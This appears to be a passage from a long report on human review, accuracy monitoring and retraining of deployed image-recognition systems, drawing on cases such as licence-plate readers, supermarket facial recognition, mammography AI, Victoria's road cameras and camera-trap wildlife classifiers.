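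Plymouth's officers could also have caught the mistake. They received the first alert on 26 June, two days before the stop, and Flock's photograph clearly showed the "10". An officer who compared the photograph with the database entry, as Roseville's rules require for every alert, could have noticed that the entry was two digits short. The police told FOX 9 that an officer who looked up the plate by hand would have received the same information from the database. That lookup wouldn't have been an independent check, because it relied on the same bad entry.

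Officers made independent checks after the stop. They looked up the car's identification number, which came back clean, and learned the reason for the alert by speaking to the manufacturer for about ten minutes. But this lookup doesn't always work. In Nebraska, the police database couldn't verify the number of a car that belonged to its manufacturer.

Lists of such incidents often blur these differences. The Institute for Justice (2026), an advocacy group, classifies both Range Rover stops as misread plates. Its list also includes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because officers had mistakenly put his plate on a hot list. Counting all such stops as camera errors would overstate the software's errors and understate the database's.

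### The wrong shopper at Sainsbury's

In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London told a man to leave after a facial recognition alert. The shop uses Facewatch, which compares customers' faces with a watchlist of suspected offenders. Sainsbury's said the software hadn't made a mistake and that staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch also blamed human error and confirmed that the man wasn't in its database.

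On this account, the software correctly identified one shopper, but staff confronted a different one. Both companies have a commercial interest in clearing the software, and no outside body has published the alert and the store's video. But if the man wasn't on the watchlist and staff were looking for somebody else, a more accurate algorithm wouldn't have helped him, and a count of the software's false matches wouldn't include him. Staff needed to compare his face with the picture in the alert just before speaking to him.

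### Reading the image before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record an answer before they see the software's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the software afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first didn't make the task take longer.

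In a German breast-screening programme, if a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection*, reported that the warning appeared for about 4,000 women and led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The researchers didn't assign women to the two groups at random, and the radiologists could see which images the software had already marked as normal.

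Hiding the software's answer isn't essential, though. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and showed them suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and required 44% fewer readings. The trial was randomized, which makes it stronger evidence than the German study.

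Neither study tested the software on its own, so neither can show that people and software together did better than either alone. *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison using past mammograms. The software alone was less accurate than the radiologists. When it decided only the cases on which it was confident and left the rest to the radiologists, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers and correctly cleared one percentage point more of the healthy women than the radiologists did alone. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were seeing only the harder cases.

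Such gains are not typical. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments on many tasks besides image recognition. On average, people and software together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the software and to hurt when the software was better.

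### Planting test cases and enforcing cancellations

Airports plant false images of weapons in the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they miss. A similar test would give an operator its own value of $m$. If reviewers approve 20 of 200 planted false alarms, they let through 10%, and the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%. The planted images should be ones that have fooled the software before, or the test will be too easy.

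Planting real targets can also make up for their rarity. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of images in which targets were common and told them after each answer whether it was right. This helped people find targets in the long stretches between bursts, where targets were rare. In Baltimore County, the students' lawyer says there are 12 false alerts a day. At that rate, planting one picture of a gun a day would mean about 8% of alerts showed a gun, but a safeguard would be needed to keep planted alerts from reaching the police.

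Requiring reviewers to compare the alert with the image adds little work. Roseville's police credit this rule with preventing wrongful stops, but no outside study has confirmed that. Marking the suspicious area may also help. Bernstein and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays with results from a supposed AI. The radiologists missed 33.0% of the problems on X-rays it wrongly called clear, but 20.7% when the suspicious area was outlined on the X-rays it flagged. Both rates were far above the 2.7% they missed with no AI result.

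The evidence on giving someone clear authority to cancel alerts comes mostly from the Kenwood incident, which suggests that a written rule isn't enough. The district already had a rule that only its safety office could validate or cancel an alert. Cancellations might work better if they also replaced the original image on every recipient's phone and went directly to the police dispatcher. Sending alerts to fewer people would help too. If 15 people receive each of 12 false alerts a day, and each person acts on one cancelled alert in 100,000, police will wrongly respond about twice every three years. With three recipients, they would do so about once every seven or eight years.

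If more people receive an alert, one of them may also catch a wrong cancellation, which would matter if the student really had a gun. The district now tells administrators to take concerns directly to its head of school safety or its head of schools. A principal can still challenge a cancellation this way, and the person who hears the objection can find out, before anyone calls the police, why staff cancelled the alert.

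## How a fall in accuracy is noticed

Recognition software that has become less accurate still returns a result for every image, at the same speed and in the same form. The operator usually doesn't know the right answers, so nothing looks wrong. Complaints reveal only some of the mistakes. If the software misreads an electricity meter, the customer will dispute a bill that is ten times too high but may keep quiet about one that is too low. When a camera misses a stolen car, the driver has no reason to report it.

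Human review doesn't reveal this kind of fall in accuracy, because mistakes made with high confidence, such as the misreadings of the power company's new meters, never reach the review queue. An operator has to look for the fall, and there are three main ways to do so.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample | Recent images chosen at random, with right answers from people | Accuracy, with a margin of error | Rare targets, and answers that arrive late or never |
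| Drift test | Old and new images without answers | Whether the images have changed | Harmless changes raise alarms, and small harmful ones may not |
| Predicted accuracy | Confidence scores for old images with answers and new ones without | An estimate of accuracy | Confident mistakes |

### Labelling a random sample

The most direct method is to draw images at random from everything the system handled, have people establish the right answers without seeing the software's, and count the mistakes. If the true accuracy is $p$, the measured accuracy will fall within a margin $E$ of it about 95% of the time when the number of images is

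$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the middle that covers 95% of a bell curve. To measure an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point, the operator needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825$$

At 30 seconds per meter photograph, that is about 15 hours of work. The number of photographs needed is practically the same whether the company handles 100,000 a year or ten million. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many, about 7,300.

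Detecting a fall takes at least two measurements, and each has its own error. If the company labels 1,825 photographs in January and another 1,825 in June, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points, so a drop from 95% to 94% could easily be chance. The estimates are also less precise for any part of the whole. If a tenth of the photographs come from one district, each sample will include about 180 of them, and the margin for that district will be about three points either way.

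Large falls take much less work to notice. At the power company's strictest threshold, the new meters raised the number of errors from 21 to about 260 in the 7,000 readings that the software accepted each day. An auditor can check 200 accepted readings in 100 minutes, and would have found an average of 0.6 errors before the change and about seven after it.

Estimating how many rare targets the software misses takes longer. If one image in 1,000 contains a target, finding 30 targets means checking about 30,000 images, which takes 250 hours at the same speed. Even then, if the software found 27 of the 30, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. Measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 targets, and therefore about 140,000 images.

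Auditors can reduce the work by sampling some images more heavily than others, as long as they know each image's chance of selection. They might check one in ten of the images that scored just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of those that scored far below it. A missed target just below the threshold then counts as ten, and one far below it counts as 1,000. The estimated number of missed targets is correct on average, but finding a single one among the low scores can change it greatly. A factory can avoid the search by sending parts with known cracks down the line, although this measures recall only on cracks of that kind.

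Roseville's police were able to sort their own alerts into misreads and correct matches because the photographs showed the right answer. Hospitals often can't check a system's output this way. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that right answers are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable once a medical system is in use.

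### Comparing new images with old ones

A drift test compares a set of new images with a set of old ones on which the software is known to work, and calculates whether chance could explain the difference between them. It can be run without knowing the right answers for the images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of this test in *Failing Loudly*.

Even a small image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so the test usually reduces each image to a few numbers first. The version that did best overall used the classifier's own confidence scores, one for each class. For each class it then found the largest gap between the old and new scores:

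$$Z = \max_z \left| F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

where $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ is the share of old images with a score of $z$ or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ is the same share among the new ones. Suppose 12% of the old images score 0.9 or less for a certain class, compared with 20% of the new ones. The gap at 0.9 is eight percentage points, and $Z$ is the largest gap at any score.

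Testing ten classes gives ten chances of finding a gap by luck, so Rabanser and colleagues divided the usual 5% limit by the number of classes. A gap then counted only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.5% of the time. The gap has to reach about 7.7 points with 1,000 images in each set, or about 17 points with 200.

They tried the test on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, after adding noise, rotating or enlarging the images, or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of these changes that the best version of the test detected.

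| New images | All changes | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 54% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

Changes that affected only some of the images were harder to detect. With 1,000 new images, the test caught 84% of changes that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one in ten images. The power company's new meters appeared in one photograph in 25, and the confidence scores for them were as high as for ordinary meters, so a test based on those scores would probably have missed them.

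A detected change also does not always mean lower accuracy. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues photographed 100 objects on a turntable, with the old images showing one side of each object and the new images showing the other. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The test also detected a difference between the training and test images in a collection of handwritten digits, which were supposed to come from the same source. The difference was real but harmless, as the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

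To find out whether a change is harmful, someone has to label a few images. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked the original software's accuracy on the images that looked most distinctively new. If accuracy was low, they treated the change as harmful. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images in the sample. The method works as a warning, but accuracy on these images is a poor estimate of accuracy on the whole sample.

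Dolin and colleagues likewise recommend separating the two questions. They propose first testing whether the data have changed. If so, the next steps are to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance agreed in advance, and then to look for the groups of patients most affected. The tolerance is important because a large enough sample will reveal even a difference too small to matter.

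Tests for changes in the images raise false alarms when they are used routinely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day on images from an unchanged source, would raise about 18 a year. Successive images from one camera also resemble each other, so a single wet afternoon can look like a lasting change. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem to later work.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence scores

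An operator would rather have an estimate of accuracy than a warning that the images have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple method for making this estimate, average thresholded confidence (ATC).

The estimate starts with labelled images held back from the old source. Suppose the power company has 10,000 of them and the software reads 9,614 correctly. The company finds the confidence score that exactly 9,614 of the images exceed, which might be 0.76. It then runs the software on 10,000 new, unlabelled photographs and counts how many score above 0.76. If 9,200 do, the predicted accuracy is 92%.

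In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the confidence score of image $x$, the method chooses the threshold $t$ so that

$$\text{share of old images with } s(x) < t \;=\; \text{error rate on old images}$$

and then predicts

$$\text{error rate on new images} \;=\; \text{share of new images with } s(x) < t$$

The threshold makes the number of readings above it equal the number of correct readings. Some readings above it are wrong, but an equal number below it are correct. The prediction is good if these two numbers are also equal on the new images.

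A network's confidence scores can often be used to estimate its accuracy on new images closely. Garg and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet on other collections showing the same classes, including sketches and other artwork. The best version of their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), predicted the network's accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. Averaging the confidence scores gave an error of 6.0 points.

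ATC did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as dog breeds missing from the software's training images. On four such tests, the same version was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, though it still did better than the other methods.

The method would also miss the problem with the power company's decimal points. The new meters all score far above 0.76, so it counts every one as correct. Predicted accuracy stays at about 96%, while true accuracy drops to about 94%.

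### How the predictions ranked in ODP-Bench

Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods in ODP-Bench, using 1,444 trained models and 29 collections of new data, 27 of them made up of images. For each collection, they ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by actual accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated, and a negative value means the models predicted to be more accurate tended to be less accurate. They called a method effective on a collection if the correlation was above 0.7.

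ATC, Agreement, neighbourhood invariance and COTT did best overall. Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether an answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered. COTT compares the software's answers on new images with the mix of right answers on old ones. Of the 27 image collections, Agreement and COTT were each effective on 18, ATC on 17, and neighbourhood invariance on 15. The table gives some of the individual correlations.

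| New images | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures with artificial distortions (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Household objects in odd positions (ObjectNet) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Animals at new camera sites (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Animals at new camera sites (TerraInc) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Chest X-rays of one patient group (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

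Artificial distortions, which earlier studies had used most, were among the easiest tests. None of the ten methods was effective on either set of animal photographs, which suggests they can't be relied on to predict how moving a camera will affect accuracy.

A hospital that followed the negative figures for X-rays would tend to pick the less accurate model. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident in such cases because they rely on misleading clues.

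An operator needs more than a high correlation between estimated and actual accuracy. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by ten points could still rank the models perfectly. That would help a buyer choose between products, but it would falsely reassure the owner of a single system.

### The assumption behind every label-free method

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work out accuracy from unlabelled images for every possible classifier unless it assumes something about how the images relate to their correct labels. The assumption must be strong enough to determine the probability that each label is correct for each new image. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so in general predicting accuracy is as hard as solving the recognition task.

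In an invented example, a factory's software passes every part. In the old images, 100 parts in 1,000 show a faint dark line. Ten of those lines are cracks and the other 90 are dirt. Cracks never appear without a line, so the software is wrong about ten parts in 1,000. Later, 200 parts in 1,000 show a line.

If the proportion of lines that are cracks has stayed the same, 20 parts are now cracked. If instead cracks have become more common and dirt still marks one sound part in 11, 120 parts are cracked and 80 are dirty. The software is wrong about 2% of parts in the first case and 12% in the second. The photographs are the same in both cases, with 200 in every 1,000 showing a line, so a method that uses only the photographs has to give the same estimate for both.

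Accuracy can also fall when the images don't change. If a customer starts rejecting scratches that it used to accept, the old software will pass parts that are now faulty, and no drift test will raise an alarm. Labelling a random sample under the new standard would expose the problem. Drift tests and predicted accuracy are therefore more useful for deciding when to label extra images than for replacing the labels.

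### Monitoring in medicine

Few medical systems seem to come with a plan for monitoring their accuracy after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment, though some manufacturers may have plans that they don't publish. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which examined devices cleared up to July 2023, found that the public summaries often lacked basic information about how the manufacturer had tested the device.

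American rules are strictest about reporting individual incidents. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to gather feedback on products in use. The FDA's guidance on medical software goes further and emphasises statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, according to Dolin and colleagues, but guidance isn't binding.

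Incident reports are a poor way to notice a gradual fall in accuracy. If software that used to find 95% of brain bleeds now finds 92%, each extra miss looks like an isolated case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of such reports and found much of the information missing, vague or wrong. The database also has no field for some of the devices' main risks, such as training images that don't resemble the patients. The 5.2% of cleared devices with a reported adverse event is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share that have gone wrong.

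In November 2024 the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry that pools hospitals' data on imaging software in routine use and lets each hospital compare its results with those of others. The college's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 uses covered by the registry, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and neck fractures. In 2026 the college also approved recommended practices that include monitoring performance over time.

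According to the American College of Radiology, its *Assess-AI* registry records the scanner, imaging protocol and software version, so a hospital can check whether a decline in accuracy began with a new machine or an update. The registry also tracks how often the software agrees with the radiologist's report. This takes far less work than labelling images again, because the radiologist has to write the report anyway.

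Radiologists' agreement with the software can overstate its accuracy, especially if they saw its answer first. Suppose radiologists correct half of the software's mistakes and never dispute a right answer. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, agreement falls only from 97.5% to 95%. If radiologists also begin to defer more to the software (automation bias), agreement may not fall at all. A hospital can measure accuracy more reliably by having a second radiologist read a random sample without seeing the software's answers.

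In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues combined agreement with checks on image quality and on the mix of answers the software gives. They concluded that such monitoring is feasible as an early warning system. This was a feasibility study, so it is still unclear whether the warnings would lead hospitals to act in time.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation already sets out how manufacturers must monitor products on the market. The EU's AI Act will add duties for all systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to tell the provider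 about risks.

Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as searching a crowd for faces, and the later one is for AI in certain regulated products. The Act doesn't specify how many images to label or how large a fall in accuracy a provider must be able to detect.

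### Missing records in Victoria

Monitoring can fail for lack of ordinary paperwork, as with the road cameras that the Australian state of Victoria, like Queensland, uses to detect phone and seatbelt offences. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) examined these cameras in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

Between July 2023 and September 2025, the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software sent 147 images to human reviewers, who passed seven to the police, and the police issued six fines. About 4% of the images sent for review led to a fine, much the same as in Queensland. VAGO found that the review process worked well and reduced the risk of wrongful fines.

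The records of the software were much worse. In March 2024 the state's justice department approved a new version, and the contractor, Jenoptik, tried it on two cameras. The department has no record of what happened after May 2024. Until it approved another version in December 2025, it couldn't be certain which software its cameras were running. If accuracy had changed in those months, nobody could have linked the change to a particular version.

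The department also measures Jenoptik against 21 performance targets, some of which concern how accurately the software and its reviewers identify offences. It accepts Jenoptik's own figures for some of the 21 without checking them, but VAGO praised the department for having another company test changes to the software.

These gaps make the programme's results hard to interpret. The share of road users caught breaking the rules fell from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% in mid-2025, according to the government's website. As in Queensland, either better driving or more missed offences would lower the figure. In surveys, the share of drivers who admitted using a phone stayed at about 52% from 2022 to 2024. VAGO calls the evidence mixed.

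A sample of the images that the software rejected could help settle the question. Victorian law requires the cameras' operators to delete such images within 24 hours, but they may keep them for up to six months if they need them for monitoring. The department has a procedure for checking the software on camera images, and the department broke the law by keeping some of these images too long. VAGO's audit doesn't report how many offences the software missed.

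Checking a random sample of the images the software rejected can quickly show whether it is missing many offences. A sample of 10,000 would contain about eight missed offences if the software finds 90% of offences, and about 70 if it finds only half. These figures assume one image per vehicle and no mistakes by reviewers or police. At ten seconds an image, one person could check the whole sample in 28 hours, well within the six months.

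## Repairing the system with new labels, retraining and broader models

If a check of 10,000 rejected photographs finds 70 missed offences, a road authority knows that its camera system needs repair but not what caused the misses. Glare on a dirty lens, a threshold set too high, or a phone holder missing from the training images could each produce the same count. Operators usually try the quickest repair first, since wiping a lens takes a minute and labelling new training images can take weeks.

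### From a clean lens to a new model

If the images have changed, staff can try to change them back by cleaning or moving the camera, replacing a lamp or shading a window. They can then compare new pictures with old ones from when the system worked. If the two match, the old test results apply again and nobody has to label anything. In the Thai eye clinics, darker rooms would probably have prevented many of the photographs from being rejected, without any new software.

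Changing the threshold takes some labelled images but no training. It reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) found this with software that detects animals in a photograph and then names the species. He used labelled photographs from his archive to choose new thresholds, raising the detector's from 0.25 to 0.50. The software then mistakenly named an animal in fewer empty photographs, but its average recall across species fell from 86.6% to 81.3%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.9%.

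Retraining or replacing the software usually takes more work, although a replacement can take little for someone who already has labelled images. Fergus replaced a detector trained for the job with MegaDetector v6, a free general one, and the share of animals found rose from about 84% to 97%. He also retrained his species classifier on the same labels, starting from a newer model. That raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.6% and took less than two hours on one graphics card. The two versions were almost equally accurate on a smaller set of photographs from contributors whose pictures he hadn't found in his archive.

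### One retraining cycle

Fergus began with DeepFaune, a classifier that a French-led group had built for European wildlife. He wanted it to identify 28 British classes, including red and grey squirrels, which DeepFaune labels only as "squirrel".

The cycle starts with choosing images to label. A random selection from a camera trap shows mostly common animals. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the two most common species made up about 71% of the images at an average camera. Builders therefore often add images of rare species, images from new sites and images that the software classifies with low confidence. Fergus cites a project that used software to help select images in this way. It matched the best accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million images with as few as 14,100 hand labels.

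Labellers often correct the software's suggestions, which is faster than labelling from scratch. For Fergus's main test, a detector drew 20,988 boxes around animals. A person then went through every image, deleted 774 boxes, added 180 and adjusted 225. Labellers may accept a suggested box too readily, so labelling a few images without suggestions is a useful check.

When labellers disagree, the builder can take the majority answer, ask an expert or leave the image out. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, measured how hard each photograph was by how much volunteers' answers varied, and used training sets that required different levels of agreement. Requiring strong agreement gives cleaner labels, but it removes the photographs that people found hard, and the software may need to be trained on those.

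Before training, the builder sets aside validation and test images. Fergus kept bursts of similar frames together, assigned test images for the rarest species first, and then fixed the split so that every later version would be tested on the same images. He first trained only a new last layer, the part of the network that turns its description of an image into a species name. In a second stage, he also adjusted the last four of the network's 24 main blocks, using steps one hundredth the size.

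The new version then needs testing on old data, to reveal anything it has forgotten, and on images from where it will be used. Fergus's software achieved an average F1 score across species of 99% on animals from his own archive, but it correctly named only 88.8% of test photographs from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. He had found that 1,039 of the 21,640 MammalWeb photographs were exact copies of pictures in his archive, so he removed every burst that contained one, leaving 20,212 photographs.

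A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that the earlier version didn't. The version with the newer starting model corrected 659 of the earlier version's errors but made 301 new ones. It did better on cats and roe deer and worse on pheasants, so someone who mainly counts pheasants might keep the older version.

When a retrained network is released, the operator has to choose the thresholds again because its confidence scores differ from the old network's. The safest approach is to run both versions for a while without acting on the new one's answers, and to keep the old one in case the new one has problems. Somebody also has to record which version is running, which Victoria's justice department failed to do for its road cameras.

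Much of this work gets little credit. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had at least one data problem that caused further trouble later in a project. They often discovered such problems only after release, and some had to collect their data again. The interviews don't measure how many hours the work takes.

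### Labels from the review queue

An operator's cheapest labels are the ones its reviewers have already produced. The power company's staff reread 1,500 doubtful meter photographs a day, and each corrected reading could serve as a training label. But each day the software misreads 240 of the 400 photographs of the new meters with such high confidence that it never sends them for review, so even a year of the reviewers' labels would include none of them.

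Adding the accepted readings as labels would make the errors worse, because 60% of the new meters' labels would be wrong and the network would learn to ignore the decimal point.

A small random sample can correct this. Suppose staff also label 1% of the 8,500 readings that the software accepts each day. That is 85 photographs, or about 43 minutes of work. On average, four will show a new meter, and the software will have misread two or three of those. After 30 days, the company will have about 120 correctly labelled photographs of new meters. By then, somebody should have noticed that the software often misreads new meters and asked for more labelled photographs of them.

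Staff label the whole queue but only 1% of the rest, so the company has to weight the labelled images as an auditor would, dividing each one's error by its chance of selection:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs that arrived, $\ell_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that staff would label image $i$, which is 1 for the queue and 0.01 for accepted readings. The queue contains 320 errors, and the day's sample contains about three, each counted as 100. The estimate is therefore about 620 errors in 10,000 photographs, or 6.2%, close to the true count of 626. Without the weights, the company would count 323 errors in 1,585 labelled images and conclude that its software was wrong 20% of the time.

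The company can use the same weights in training, so that the software doesn't treat dim and blurred photographs as typical. Very large weights make training erratic because a few images dominate, so the company might limit the weights and collect more photographs of whatever turns up in the random sample.

Random checks can also find mistakes in the labels. Fergus's software reported animals in 848 MammalWeb photographs that had been labelled empty. He checked a random 48 of them, and at least five did show an animal.

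### What local labels bought

On the MammalWeb photographs, Fergus's retrained software gave the exact right answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the latest version of DeepFaune. Most of that gain comes from having more specific labels. When he also accepted broader answers, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel, DeepFaune scored 91.4% and his own software still scored 88.8%.

The local labels therefore gave British users the species names they need but did not improve recognition overall. The longer list also allowed more kinds of error. The software labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species absent from the test. It also gave an animal label to 30% of the empty photographs, compared with 11% for DeepFaune. The test had only three pictures of red squirrels, all from one burst, and the software labelled all three as grey squirrels.

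Fergus also varied the number of training images, each showing one animal cut out of a photograph. The table gives averages over three training runs at each training-set size. In the MammalWeb scores, the broader answers count as correct.

| Training images | Score on his own archive (average F1) | Accuracy on MammalWeb | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,270 | 99.0% | 88.7% | 22 minutes |
| 10,681 | 99.2% | 88.8% | 21 minutes |
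| 21,360 | 99.0% | 88.2% | 31 minutes |
| 42,719 | 99.3% | 87.9% | 44 minutes |

Ten times as many labels did not measurably improve accuracy, since the differences were no larger than those between runs on the same number of images. The starting model had already learned a lot about European animals, and the additional images came from the same archive, so they may have added few new backgrounds.

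Older networks seem to have needed more labels. Fergus reports that Schneider and colleagues found an average recall of 75% for species with fewer than 500 training images and 97% for those with more than 1,000. Fergus's smallest set had about 150 images per class. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different animals and sites, and an average of 150 images per class can include a rare species with only a few.

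Jeon and colleagues tested retraining at fixed sites over time. They started with BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on images of living things, which can name a species without any local training. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about a month, retrained the model on all the labels up to a given period, and tested it on the next one. The table gives averages for 20 cameras.

| Method | Average accuracy per species |
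|---|---|
| No local training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past labels | 53.2% |
| Improved retraining on past labels | 82.2% |
| Improved retraining on labels from the whole period | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining made the software worse at all 20 cameras. The training labels came mostly from one or two common species, and the mix of animals changed from month to month. The accuracy measure exaggerates the harm because it gives rare and common species equal weight. For example, a retrained model that favours deer would lose less overall accuracy at a camera that mostly photographs deer.

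The improved method made two changes. It left the original network alone and learned only small additions to it, a technique called LoRA. It also allowed for the number $n_k$ of training images of each species when it calculated the confidence in the right answer $y$ during training:

$$c_y = \frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score for species $k$. With 900 pictures of deer and 100 of badgers, equal raw scores already give 90% confidence in deer. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that deer are common, and its raw scores can reflect what is in the picture. In use, the software drops the counts and picks the species with the highest raw score.

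The gains were mostly at cameras where the original model was weak. At one, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 82.6%. But even the improved method lowered accuracy at five of the 20 cameras, four of which had started above 80%. The result in the last row of the table isn't achievable in practice, because it uses labels from future months.

Jeon and colleagues tried to predict whether an update would help, using confidence scores and image features, but did about as well as guessing. Stopping updates early is also risky. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, models frozen after a quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on later pictures, below the 76.2% for models with no local training. Models frozen after three quarters averaged 82.7%. These averages cover different stretches of time, so they are only roughly comparable.

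### How retraining can damage a good model

Retraining can cause such damage by spoiling features the network had already learned. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network on ten pairs of familiar and changed image sets. Training only the last layer gave 83% accuracy on familiar images and 66% on changed ones. Training the whole network gave 85% and 59%, so a builder who tested only on familiar images would have chosen the method that did worse on changed ones.

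A small invented example follows their explanation. Suppose the software scores an animal on two clues, its outline $x_1$ and the pattern of its coat $x_2$:

$$\text{score} = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

The correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has already produced the right features, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, but the new last layer starts at $v = 0.2$. The local training images were all taken at night and show no pattern, so $x_2$ is always zero in them.

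Training only the last layer raises $v$ to 1, which makes the score right for both clues. Training everything at once raises $v$ to about 0.79 and $b_1$ to about 1.26. Their product is 1, so the software is again perfect on night pictures. But $b_2$ doesn't change, because no training image depended on it, so the coat pattern in a daylight picture counts for only 79% of what it should.

The remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network, so that the features change less. This was about one percentage point better than training everything at once on familiar images, and ten points better on changed ones. Fergus's two-stage recipe follows the same order. Training everything at once can still work better when the new images differ little from the old ones or the pretrained features are poor.

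### Training for places and years not yet seen

Some models work at new sites without local labels. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model from Gabon that was right on 90% of images from 227 camera stations outside its training data. An American model was right on 81.8% of Canadian images of the same species.

Researchers have proposed many training methods to make such success more reliable. A common one compares several training sites and penalises the network for using features that differ between them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested these methods on seven image collections, including camera-trap pictures, and tuned each method with equal care. None beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

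WILDS, a set of ten tests that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, gave similar results. On camera-trap images from new sites, ordinary training achieved an average F1 score across species of 31.0%, while three special methods scored 32.8%, 23.9% and 15.1%. Forcing a network to treat all sites alike can hurt its performance when the sites have different animals.

Accuracy can also fall as images change over time. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained software to tell boys from girls in American high-school yearbook photographs taken before 1970. It was right on 98.0% of other photographs from those years but only 79.5% of later ones, and 63.1% in its worst period. Accuracy in classifying land use from satellite pictures fell less, from 58.1% on images up to 2015 to 54.1% on images from the next two years.

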